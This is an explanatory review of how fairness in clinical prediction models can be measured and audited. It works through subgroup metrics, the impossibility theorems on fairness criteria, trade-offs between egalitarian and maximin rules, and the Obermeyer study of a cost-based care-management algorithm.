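# Operationalising fairness in clinical machine learning: from principles to auditable practice

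## What fairness means for a clinical model, and what makes it checkable

A clinical prediction model is software that turns patient data into a score or label for use in care, such as the risk of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Hospitals use these models to warn of deterioration, read images and rank patients for treatment. Many newer models are built with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns associated with illness in past records, whereas older tools followed rules that clinicians wrote. Almost every guideline on the subject says that the models must be fair, roughly meaning that a patient's sex, age, ethnicity or income should not determine how well the model works for them. Operationalising fairness means turning that principle into measurements, limits and duties definite enough that two people looking at the same model would agree on whether it passes.

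### From patient record to alarm

*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an early-warning model for intensive care. It predicts circulatory failure, the point at which a patient's circulation can no longer supply the organs, up to 12 hours ahead. The model was trained on records from Inselspital, a hospital in Bern, from January 2008 to June 2016. These contain monitor readings, laboratory results, drugs, age, sex and reason for admission, but no direct entry for circulatory failure. The team therefore used a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome. They labelled a patient as being in circulatory failure when arterial lactate was above 2 mmol/L and mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg, a rule that clinicians approved.

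The trained model produces a new score every five minutes. If the score exceeds a decision threshold, the model triggers an alarm. Otherwise, staff get no message. The patient can benefit from an alarm only if a nurse notices and believes it and a doctor chooses a treatment, such as fluids or a drug that raises blood pressure, in time to help.

### The basic measures

The following figures are invented. They suppose 1,000 patients, each with one score, and a model that gives only three different scores.

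| Predicted risk | Patients | Circulatory failure within 12 hours | No failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 20% | 120 | 24 | 96 |
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 784 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

At a threshold of 50%, the model flags the 80 patients in the top row. Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom it flags, here 20 of 900, or about 2%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 60 of 80, or 75%.

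Lowering the threshold to 10% makes the second row trigger the alarm too. Sensitivity rises to 84%, the false positive rate rises to about 13%, and positive predictive value drops to 42%. The model and the patients are unchanged, so reporting any of these three measures without the threshold is incomplete.

Calibration and AUROC do not depend on a threshold. Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency, and the invented model has it exactly: of the 120 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 24 went into failure, which is 20%. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs in the table, and a tie counts as half. A patient with failure in the top row outranks 880 of the patients without failure and ties with 20, which makes 890. Doing the same for the other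 rows gives

(60 × 890 + 24 × 832 + 16 × 392) / 90,000 = 0.88,

where 0.5 would be no better than tossing a coin.

These measures can all look acceptable while the model performs poorly for a particular group. Suppose that 65 of the 100 patients with circulatory failure are men and 35 are women, and that the alarm at the 50% threshold catches 45 of the men and 15 of the women. Sensitivity is then 69% for men and 43% for women, but the numbers in the table are the same as before. People who measure fairness therefore repeat the calculation for each subgroup, meaning a set of patients who share a characteristic such as sex, age band or diagnosis.

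Two common criteria are equal opportunity, which requires the same sensitivity in every subgroup, and equalized odds, which also requires the same false positive rate. These are the usual definitions, and *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, a 2025 review, gives equivalent ones. However, Hoche and colleagues' table of definitions gives equalized odds as "same AUROC", which is a different condition. Two groups can have identical AUROCs while a shared threshold catches 69% of the cases in one group and 43% in the other, because AUROC measures how well the scores rank patients within each group and ignores where the scores fall relative to the threshold. A developer could therefore truthfully report equalized odds by Hoche and colleagues' definition while failing the usual one.

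### Fair models and fair outcomes

Everything so far concerns model fairness, which is similar performance across subgroups. Outcome fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in the health outcomes that follow from using the model. Hoche and colleagues treat the two as separate problems. For their own alarm, for example, they count an episode of circulatory failure as detected if the alarm sounded at any time in the 12 hours before. An alarm eleven hours ahead therefore scores the same as one five minutes ahead, though the later alarm leaves little time for treatment. If the late alarms fell mostly on one group, its patients would have less time for treatment even though sensitivity was equal across groups. Hoche and colleagues therefore propose comparing lead time between groups as well.

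A model with comparable results in every demographic group may still widen inequity if only well-resourced academic centres have it, according to a 2026 review of 23 studies, *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*. Conversely, good outcomes do not prove that a model is fair, because ward staff may compensate for its weaknesses, for instance by checking more often on the patients it tends to miss.

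People disagree about which of the two should be the basis for moral judgement. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) defend what they call affirmative algorithms, which perform better for traditionally disadvantaged groups than for advantaged ones. They accept that such a model fails the standard fairness metrics, but argue that the moral judgement should not rest on the algorithm's decisions. Hoche and colleagues want developers to examine every difference in performance, including those that favour unprivileged patients. The two positions are partly compatible, since one can examine a gap and then decide to keep it. But someone who keeps it to promote health equity needs to know what happened to the patients.

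Fairness research has mostly measured the model rather than its effect on patients. *What is Fair?* (2024), a review of definitions in health machine learning, sorts them into group, individual and causal frameworks. Group definitions compare subgroups, individual ones require similar results for similar patients, and causal ones consider, for example, whether the output would change if a patient's sex or ethnicity had been different. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 studies and found group definitions in 93% of them. Of the studies using group definitions, about four in five compared performance measures like those above. All 467 used retrospective data, which is poorly suited to showing how an alarm affects a patient. Because these studies were all about fairness, they probably overstate how much attention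 fairness gets in ordinary clinical models.

### Where unfairness enters

Most items in the list below come from Hoche and colleagues. The first comes from Duke-Margolis' *Preventing Bias and Inequities* (2022), a health policy paper based on interviews, a public meeting and a literature review.

- The framing of the problem, or of what the user should do next, can be inequitable before anyone touches the data.
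- Under-represented groups give the model few examples to learn from, as with dark skin in the image collections behind many dermatology models.
- Missing data may cluster in certain groups, for example among patients who drop out of follow-up.
- Proxy labels can fit some patients worse than others: in Bern, neurological patients were on drugs that kept their blood pressure up, so the 65 mmHg rule suited them badly.
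- The patients on whom a hospital uses the model may differ from those in the training data.
- Staff may rely too heavily on the model (automation bias), which hurts most where it is least accurate.
- Staff may ignore it (dismissal bias), often because frequent false alarms have worn them out, and may do so more for some patients than for others.

In the best-known case of a bad proxy, an American algorithm used past health spending as a measure of health need and so further disadvantaged Black patients.

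Deleting protected attributes from a model's data works badly as a fairness remedy in medicine. These attributes are characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability on which law or ethics forbids unjustified differences in treatment. Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* that models have recovered such characteristics from data with no obvious trace of them. Ignoring sex can also make a score unfair. Liu and colleagues give the example of MELD, a score that helps decide who gets a liver transplant. It relies on creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function that is typically lower in women than in men. Applying one reference standard to both sexes made women's kidneys look healthier than they were and lowered their chance of a transplant.

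Some conditions are harder to predict in some patients for biological or clinical reasons, so a gap in a model's performance is not always unfair. Hoche and colleagues still want developers to document these gaps so that a hospital can restrict the model's use.

### What the principle documents leave open

According to *A scientometric analysis of fairness in health AI literature*, the European Commission defines fairness as an "equal and just distribution of benefit and cost", free of bias, discrimination and stigmatisation, together with the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. In the United States, the National Institute for Minority Health and Health Disparities and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality convened the panel behind *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias*, whose stated aim is to prevent and mitigate bias and so promote equity. *Adopting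 and expanding ethical principles for generative artificial intelligence*, a 2023 proposal, comes closer to the practical problem because its equity principle calls for standards on fairness metrics, but the principle names neither a metric nor a value.

These principles are hard to object to but also hard to apply. Most readers would agree that the invented alarm's 69% against 43% is not a just distribution of benefit, but the Commission's wording does not settle whether 62% against 57% is. The right to contest is awkward here as well, because when the alarm misses a patient it does not go off, and neither the patient nor the nurse knows that there was a decision to contest.

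To judge a model's fairness, researchers have to choose which groups to compare, and in practice they follow the habits of the field. Liu and colleagues found race or ethnicity in 56% of studies, sex or gender in 52% and age in 30%, with other attributes much less common. Local records also limit the choice. The Bern data did not include ethnicity or socioeconomic status, so no one could test the alarm for either. They did include the reason for admission, so the team could look for the problem with neurological patients, a group that few general principles would suggest checking.

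Someone must also choose the fairness metric, because several of the criteria cannot all hold at once. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls this a policy choice, since the right trade-off in emergency triage differs from the right one in screening. The Bern alarm team put sensitivity first, because a missed circulatory failure can kill and a false alarm mostly wastes time.

The literature disagrees most openly about how large a performance gap a model may have. Balagopalan and colleagues want explicit standards, including maximum permissible differences in performance between demographic groups. Without them, they argue, very different models can all pass as sufficiently "fair". Hoche and colleagues decline to set a number and instead ask developers to weigh whether the gap is statistically significant, how large it is, how many patients it affects and how badly an error would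 harm them. A single limit for every model would be arbitrary, since a five-point gap in sensitivity matters more in a model for circulatory failure than in one that sends reminders about routine check-ups. But if developers decide what is acceptable after seeing the results, they can pass any model. A hospital could avoid both problems by setting a limit for a specific model and use before testing, which is compatible with Hoche and colleagues' reasoning.

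If the gap is too large, the remedy is also undecided. The developer might collect more data, change the label or adjust scores for one group. The hospital might restrict the model to patients for whom it works, or drop it.

Even detailed frameworks don't specify who is responsible for decisions about fairness once a model is in use. Hoche and colleagues set out twelve action points, seven of which begin "Developers should". The other five concern the model in use, such as that monitoring should be in place and users should receive instruction, but none is assigned to anyone. A hospital could therefore adopt the whole list without making anyone responsible for checking the subgroup results.

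The answers also need to be recorded. Balagopalan and colleagues complain that equity analyses are often cursory and appear in supplementary tables that the main text hardly discusses.

### The 2021 call and the collection that followed

The slogan for this line of work comes from *Equity in essence* (2021), a commentary in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* by Judy Wawira Gichoya, Liam McCoy, Leo Anthony Celi and Marzyeh Ghassemi. Its subtitle is a call for "operationalising fairness in machine learning for healthcare". The journal followed it with a special collection, which Parbhoo, Wawira Gichoya and colleagues introduced in *Operationalising fairness in medical algorithms* (2022). They cited the commentary for the premise that guidelines for developing medical models, and protocols for regulating them, tend to overlook fairness and unintended unequal effects.

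The collection has eight papers. Some test models for particular diseases, including one that compares liver disease predictions for men and women and one that examines heart-risk estimates in light of clinical guidelines. Others deal with suicide prediction, early Alzheimer's disease, insurance payments and the global imbalance in eye-disease AI. One proposes a platform for evaluating algorithms, and one is a philosophical paper on whether medical algorithms can be fair at all. This range is reasonable for a young field, but the papers address separate problems and do not together provide a procedure for checking fairness.

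The editorial's own standard is also hard to apply. Parbhoo and colleagues write that algorithms should predict an outcome "as if the world were fair", but no hospital has records from that world to test against. The aim can conflict with calibration too. If poor care has raised a group's real risk of an event, a model that predicts the group's risk under good care will understate its current risk. Such a prediction may be better for deciding where money should go, but it could be harmful in a bedside alarm.

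Three years after the call, *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* still found researchers using "fairness" and "equity" vaguely and still recommended that the field pursue agreed definitions. Gichoya, McCoy and Celi also helped write that paper.

### What makes a claim auditable

To audit a model's fairness, a checker needs a stated claim about it, evidence and records to check the claim against, and the ability to find the claim false.

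"The alarm is fair to women" is not a useful claim, because no result would contradict it. "At a threshold of 50%, sensitivity for women is within five percentage points of sensitivity for men" can be checked, and it is false on the invented figures. A checkable claim can still be weak. A promise to keep the gap under 30 points would pass on the same figures, so the wording of the claim deserves as much debate as the test.

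The evidence has to include the counts behind the percentages, since 15 women out of 35 is far weaker support than 150 out of 350. It should also come from patients like those the model will be used for. Two thirds of the studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed used only public datasets. Such studies may provide a lot of evidence about a method but very little about how fair a model will be for a particular hospital's patients.

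The record ties the fairness claim to one particular model by listing its version, threshold and label definition, the period covered, the subgroup counts and the name of whoever accepted the result. In the table above, changing the threshold alone moved sensitivity from 60% to 84%, so last year's fairness result may not apply if the threshold has since changed. The record should also include scores that did not trigger an alarm, because these include the scores of patients the model missed. A model card, a short standard document on a model's purpose, data, performance and limits, can hold much of this information.

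Checking a fairness claim requires a person as well as documents. That person needs access to the data, enough skill to redo the calculations, and a position in which a bad result would not harm them. Someone must also be obliged to act on what they find. If a developer picks the groups, the metric and the tolerable gap, and then reports that the model passes, nobody is in a position to reject the claim, even if the developer is honest and careful.

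## Why agreement on fairness does not settle which model to build

An independent auditor with access to a hospital's data still has to know which measure should match across groups of patients. Several measures seem equally fair, but when a disease is more common in one group than in another, a model that satisfies one of them will usually have to fail another. This conflict is mathematical, so better software will not remove it. But the mathematics alone cannot establish how large the conflict is on a particular ward, or which criterion the hospital should give up.

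### Five criteria

In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 patients each. The disease affects 200 patients in group A and 100 in group B, so its prevalence, the share of a group with the disease, is 20% in A and 10% in B. A model flags 80% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones in each group.

| Criterion | What has to match | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
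| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and false positive rate | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% |
| Equal predictive value | Share of flagged patients who are ill | 67% (160 of 240) | 47% (80 of 170) |
| Demographic parity | Share of all patients whom the model flags | 24% | 17% |
| Calibration within groups | Frequency of disease at each predicted risk | 67% if flagged, 5% if not | 47% if flagged, 2% if not |

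The model meets the top two criteria and fails the other three, so its developer could honestly advertise it as fair and a critic could honestly disagree.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds with decisions such as loans in mind. Both require that everyone who would repay a loan has the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. In a hospital, this means every patient who will deteriorate should have the same chance of setting off the alarm.

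These criteria were meant to replace demographic parity. A hospital could meet demographic parity by flagging the right patients in group A and the same percentage of group B at random. A perfect model would fail demographic parity, because it would flag the 20% of group A and 10% of group B who should be flagged.

Equalized odds is easy to audit because checking it for two groups takes only eight counts: the numbers of ill and healthy patients who were flagged and not flagged in each group. However, Hardt and colleagues show that no test based only on such counts can distinguish certain situations that people would judge differently. A model might flag fewer women because it relies on a marker that really predicts the disease, or because it relies on one that merely tracks sex, and the counts could be the same in both cases.

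Calibration within groups guarantees equal predictive value for a model with only two outputs, like the one in the table, but not for a model with a range of scores. Suppose an alarm sounds at any predicted risk of 20% or more, and the scores are accurate in both groups. In one group, the alarm flags 80 patients with a risk of 75% and 120 with a risk of 20%. Of these 200 patients, 84 fall ill, so the predictive value is 42%. In the other group, it flags 40 patients with a risk of 75% and 160 with a risk of 20%. Of these, 62 fall ill, so the predictive value is 31%.

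### Where the conflict comes from

Positive predictive value (PPV) depends on prevalence (p), sensitivity (TPR, for true positive rate) and the false positive rate (FPR):

PPV = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

For the two groups this gives

A: 0.20 × 0.80 / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67

B: 0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 / 0.17 = 0.47

Healthy patients outnumber ill ones by four to one in group A and by nine to one in group B. The same 10% error rate therefore produces more false alarms per true alarm in group B than in group A.

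Suppose the hospital wants flags to have the same predictive value, 67%, in both groups while keeping sensitivity at 80%. Group B then has 80 true alarms and can have only 40 false ones, which is about 4.4% of its 900 healthy patients. Group A's false positive rate is still 10%, so equalized odds fails. The hospital could instead lower group A's predictive value to 47% by giving its healthy patients more false alarms, but this would raise their false positive rate to 22.5%, compared with 10% in group B. Changing only group B's sensitivity cannot work, because with 90 false alarms, a predictive value of 67% would require 180 true ones, and the group has only 100 ill patients.

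The 4.4% is also hard to reach in practice. Raising the threshold for group B would reduce false alarms but would normally also miss more ill patients. To cut false alarms while keeping sensitivity at 80%, the developer needs a model that predicts better in group B.

*Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) works through a similar case with two groups, in which the outcome has a prevalence of 20% and 30%. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, half of the flagged patients in the first group have the outcome, compared with about 63% in the second. To make a flag equally likely to be correct in both groups without changing the test's overall discrimination, the second group's false positive rate has to rise to about 39%. Healthy people in that group would then get false alarms at nearly twice the rate of healthy people in the first.

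### The theorems and their exceptions

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranges the formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same sensitivity but different prevalence, their false positive rates have to differ.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, software that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high-risk label had the same predictive value for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal predictive value made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

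*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for scores rather than yes-or-no labels. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of ill patients is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of healthy patients. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or prevalence is equal in the two groups.

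A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of the ill patients in a group and y that of the healthy ones. If the scores are calibrated, the average over the whole group equals its prevalence:

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, so y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

Suppose a model is calibrated in two groups of patients, with a disease prevalence of 20% in one and 10% in the other. If ill patients have an average predicted risk of 0.5 in both groups, healthy patients must average 0.125 in the first group and about 0.056 in the second. When ill patients have the same average in both groups, healthy patients can do so too only if prediction is perfect, with every ill patient given a risk of 1 and every healthy patient a risk of 0.

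When prevalence is equal across groups, the conditions can all hold, but the only guaranteed way to meet them is to give every patient the same score, which is useless. A yes-or-no alarm can also avoid the conflict if it never goes off for a healthy patient, because its predictive value is then 100% in every group, even if it misses many ill patients.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version: a score can nearly meet all three conditions only in situations close to one of the two exceptions. The conflict is small when prevalences are close. At prevalences of 11% and 10%, the alarm above would have predictive values of 50% and 47%, a difference few ward staff would notice. A hospital should therefore calculate the size of the conflict from its own figures before deciding that it faces a dilemma.

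Replacing the model with a doctor would not avoid the problem, because the theorem applies to any way of assigning risk scores, including human judgement. Paulus and Kent think the replacement would only obscure the problem.

All of these results use the recorded diagnosis as the truth. Paulus and Kent give the example of thyroid and breast cancer, whose recorded rates are inflated in affluent communities compared with underserved ones. Differences in recorded prevalence may therefore be partly due to differences in testing. A model could have equal sensitivity for recorded cancers across groups and still fail patients with undiagnosed cancer.

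### One threshold for everyone

Some statisticians drop the demand for equal error rates. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that a decision-maker should usually estimate risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes if they help, and then treat people at the same risk the same way.

Sensitivity will usually differ between groups under this policy. The invented example in the previous section had 80 patients at 75% risk, 120 at 20% and 800 at 2%, and an alarm threshold of 50% caught 60% of the cases. Suppose a second group has 160 patients at 75%, 40 at 20% and 800 at 2%. The same threshold catches 120 of its 144 cases, or 83%. Patients at the same risk get the same treatment, and the gap of 23 points comes entirely from how risk is spread within each group. The hospital could close the gap by sounding the alarm for some patients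 at 20% risk in the first group while ignoring patients at 20% in the second, but that is hard to defend to the second group.

The argument depends on the quality of the risk estimates, which calibration does not guarantee. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. Its scores can be perfectly calibrated even though it turns away creditworthy people from poorer areas. A clinical model that gave everyone in a district the district's average risk would have the same defect. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that a single threshold can be wrong where a decision has wider effects, for example on the long-run distribution of wealth.

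### Closing the gap or raising the worst-off

Even a hospital that has settled on sensitivity as its measure has to decide what counts as an improvement. Hoche and colleagues offer two goals. The egalitarian rule picks the model with the smallest gap between the best-off and worst-off groups. Maximin, short for "maximise the minimum", picks the model that does most for the worst-off group. In this invented case, 900 ill patients belong to a larger group and 100 to a smaller one:

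| Model | Sensitivity, larger group | Sensitivity, smaller group | Gap | Ill patients detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 60% | 24 points | 816 |
| X | 70% | 69% | 1 point | 699 |
| Y | 80% | 72% | 8 points | 792 |

The egalitarian rule picks X and maximin picks Y. Anyone who only counts detected patients would keep the original.

X detects fewer patients than Y in both groups, so it is difficult to justify when Y is available. Choosing X would be close to levelling down, which achieves equality by making some patients worse off and nobody better off. Trained models also carry this risk. The choice between Y and the original is harder, because Y catches 12 more patients in the smaller group but misses 36 more in the larger one. Someone who thinks the smaller group has been badly served for long enough may accept that trade-off, but someone who gives every missed patient equal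 weight will reject it.

Hoche and colleagues prefer maximin when the worst-off group is large or more likely to suffer serious complications from the model's mistakes. They also say that if a hospital will see very few patients from the group, correcting the model may do more harm than good overall. This is sensible for a single hospital, but it makes the importance of a group's disadvantage depend on the group's size, and maximin was appealing because it ignored size.

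They also describe maximin as a minimum standard that even the worst-off group must reach, which is a different rule. With a minimum of 65%, X and Y both pass, and the hospital still has to choose between them. A minimum standard is easier to audit, though, because an auditor can apply it to a single model. To confirm that a developer followed maximin or the egalitarian rule, the auditor would need the results of every alternative the developer tried.

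### Models that work better for disadvantaged patients

Both rules compare the model's own figures. Grote and Keeling, who defend affirmative algorithms, would instead compare the diagnoses clinicians reach with the model's help.

Grote and Keeling use the example of an algorithm that estimates the severity of knee pain from X-rays. Doctors commonly grade these X-rays on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago in a white British population. The scale explains only a small part of the extra pain that Black and poorer patients in the United States report. Researchers trained the algorithm on a more varied sample, using patients' own reports of their pain, and it explained much more of this extra pain. Since doctors consider pain severity when deciding whom to refer for surgery, the algorithm might allow more Black patients to have an operation instead of opioids. It might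 also be less accurate for white patients. Grote and Keeling admit that this is speculation but assume it for the sake of argument.

They suppose that a clinician is right for 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients, while the algorithm is right for 90% of Black patients and 70% of white patients. If the two average their pain scores, accuracy should be 80% for both groups. If the clinician defers to the algorithm whenever she is unsure and it is confident, accuracy should be 90% for both.

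These figures are optimistic. The accuracy of an average depends on how often the clinician and the algorithm are each wrong, and on whether they are wrong about the same patients. Deferring works only if clinicians know when they are likely to be wrong, which Grote and Keeling explicitly assume. But they also cite research in which clinicians held false beliefs about Black people's sensitivity to pain, and a clinician with such a belief could be confident when she is wrong.

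They also consider having the algorithm read all the Black patients' X-rays and the clinician read all the white patients'. In theory, this gives 90% accuracy for both groups. They reject it as degrading, so equal accuracy is evidently not enough for them.

Grote and Keeling would permit such an algorithm only under certain conditions. There has to be a good reason to think it suits its purpose, because more surgery would do harm if the extra pain comes from stress or heavy work rather than the knee. Hospitals should also watch for gradual changes in how staff use it, listen to the patients it affects, and test it in the field. In one experiment on criminal justice, people who saw an algorithm's risk scores adjusted the risk upward for Black defendants and downward for white ones. Grote and Keeling knew of no similar study in healthcare. They therefore have a reasonable argument that such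 a model could be fair, but very little evidence that any particular one is. Checking a model would require records of the final diagnoses, ideally with and without the algorithm.

### Questions that come before the metric

Ethicists raise three difficulties and a dilemma that no choice of metric resolves. The first difficulty is that the data come only from people who reached a doctor. Patients who cannot pay, travel or take time off work leave fewer records, so a model may treat everyone in the database alike and still work poorly for these patients. The remedy is better access to care, which a developer cannot provide.

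Another difficulty arises at the design stage, when someone decides to spend money on a model for a particular disease rather than on another model or more nurses. Patients rarely take part in that decision, and once the model exists, fairness auditors take the decision for granted.

People also disagree about what justice requires. Philosophers often propose settling such disagreements through a fair procedure, in which everyone affected gets a hearing, the reasons are public, and people can appeal. This suits a national screening programme, but no hospital could do it for every model it buys. Even after such a procedure, the technical staff who turn the decision into code have to interpret it, and they have their own views of justice.

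The dilemma is about accountability. An opaque algorithm may be less biased than the doctors who use it, but a doctor who follows it may be unable to explain her decision. If doctors rely on their own judgement, they can answer for their decisions, but their bias may return. Doctors cannot always reconstruct their own reasoning either, which makes the choice less stark.

Social scientists have grouped such concerns under three pillars: transparency, impartiality and inclusion. Transparency means people can understand a model and someone is accountable for it. Impartiality concerns where the data came from and how staff use the results. Inclusion covers complete records and a role for patients and families. The pillars are a useful reminder of what error rates leave out, but they are not ranked and can conflict. For example, fuller records make inequality easier to measure, but an undocumented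 migrant may be safer without a record.

### Choosing by the cost of errors

Clinicians can reply to the theorems that a missed case and a false alarm rarely do equal harm, so a hospital can equalise the more harmful error across groups and accept differences in the other. Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026) take this view in *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations*. They do not treat fairness as a single universal demand for equality, and they report false positives and false negatives separately so that one cannot hide the other.

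Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, apply this idea to particular uses. For each use, they ask who reads the score and when, what action follows, and what harm each kind of error does, and then choose the measure to compare across groups. Their experiments use only synthetic data, but this argument about clinical decisions doesn't depend on the experiments.

For sepsis alerts, there is a strong argument for giving priority to the rate of missed cases, at a fixed alarm rate. In one study of septic shock, each hour's delay in effective treatment was associated with a fall in survival of roughly 7.6%. A false alarm leads to unnecessary antibiotics and blood tests, and tires the staff. Giving priority to missed cases rules out equal predictive value as the main fairness test, and I doubt many intensive care doctors would object.

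Fixing the alarm rate leaves open whether the rate applies to the hospital as a whole or to each group. If each group gets the same share of alarms, this reintroduces demographic parity, and the group with more sepsis will tend to have more of its cases missed. False alarms can also cause missed cases. Suppose groups A and B are on different wards, with sensitivity of 80% on both and predictive values of 67% and 47%. If nurses act on 90% of alarms on the first ward but only 70% on the second, where false alarms have worn them down, then 72% of cases get a response on the first ward and 56% on the second.

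A deeper problem is that the same reasoning about harms also supports Corbett-Davies and Goel's single threshold. If a missed case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, an alarm is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 10%, because at that level nine needless alarms balance one case caught. That threshold applies to every patient, and sensitivity will differ between groups if their risks are distributed differently. To equalise it, the hospital would have to sound alarms that are not worthwhile by its own figures, or withhold some that are. Weighing harms can justify different thresholds if a missed case is more dangerous in one group, as it may be for frail patients. Otherwise, it establishes which error is worse but not whether groups should bear that error equally.

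Readmission support is a harder case, in which the score helps staff decide which patients get home nursing visits and early follow-up after leaving hospital. Roy and colleagues again treat missed cases as the more serious error. They argue that a false positive only wastes resources. Poor housing, lack of transport and lack of insurance all raise the risk of readmission, so if a model overlooks a disadvantaged group, the people the support was meant for do not get it.

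But when places are limited, a wasted place is one that another patient needed. Paulus and Kent call such decisions polar because everyone would prefer a high score, which brings a benefit. Fairness in their sense becomes an issue when patients compete in this way. In a non-polar decision, such as whether to take a statin, patient and doctor both want the right answer, and an unbiased model is enough.

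Groups A and B illustrate this if "ill" now means "will be readmitted". The model flags 410 patients, but the hospital has places for only 300 visits. A lottery among those flagged would reach about 59% of the future readmissions in each group, 176 in all. Ranking by risk would put all 240 flagged patients from group A first, since 67% of them will be readmitted, compared with 47% of those flagged in group B. This would reach 188 future readmissions, 12 more than the lottery, but only 28% of those in group B, about half the lottery's share. The costs of the two errors are the same under both schemes, so they don't determine which is fairer.

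Whether a decision is polar can also depend on how and when a model is used. A sepsis alert becomes polar when two alarms sound at once and there is only one rapid-response team. Paulus and Kent mention equations for kidney function, which doctors use both to set drug doses and to prioritise patients for transplants. The same equation may need a different fairness test for each use, so an audit has to specify the use as well as the model.

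Roy and colleagues let each institution decide which violations are acceptable. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), written with clinicians and patients, advises readers to look for an explicit reason for the developer's choice of metric. For an alarm, that reason should include how much worse a missed case is assumed to be than a false alarm, and who set that ratio. A sepsis survivor might set it at nine to one and a nurse who silences alarms all night at four to one, which would raise the alarm threshold from 10% to 20%.

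## Studies of algorithms already in use

A hospital can calculate the conflicts between fairness criteria on paper, but it also needs to know how the tools it has already bought fail. Researchers have examined several such tools using the records of patients whom the tools had scored. In the best-known case, from 2019, the usual checks could not have found the fault because they compared the model's predictions with the wrong label.

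### The health-cost algorithm

American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people a year.

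Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 whose insurance contracts made the hospital bear some of the financial risk. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as White. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

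The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital used this prediction as a measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' actual health, starting with the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8.

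A count of diagnoses depends on who gets diagnosed, so the team also looked at test results. At the same score, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, the team estimated that these gaps correspond to mortality differences of 7.6% and 30%.

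The team ran a simulation to find out how this affected places on the programme. They compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, gave the place to the Black patient if that patient was sicker, and repeated this until patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure is better treated as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of the share a fair model would select. The simulation used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance, and it gave no places to sicker White patients below the threshold. When the team trained a real model to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group.

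### Why the usual checks missed it

The algorithm was well calibrated to cost for both races, so a developer who checked calibration separately by race would have found almost no problem. At the median score, Black patients later incurred $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

But a model is always calibrated to a particular label. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the White patient will cost $10,000 and the Black patient $8,199. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the White patient higher, so more accurate cost predictions cannot correct the ranking.

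Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients may struggle to get to appointments or take time off work, even with insurance. Patients' distrust and doctors' prejudices may also matter. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients on average ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker. Comparing only these averages would also have been misleading, because it might have suggested that a cost label favoured Black patients.

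The industry's measure of accuracy would not have revealed this fault either. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, on how well they predicted cost, so a product could rank first and still have the same fault.

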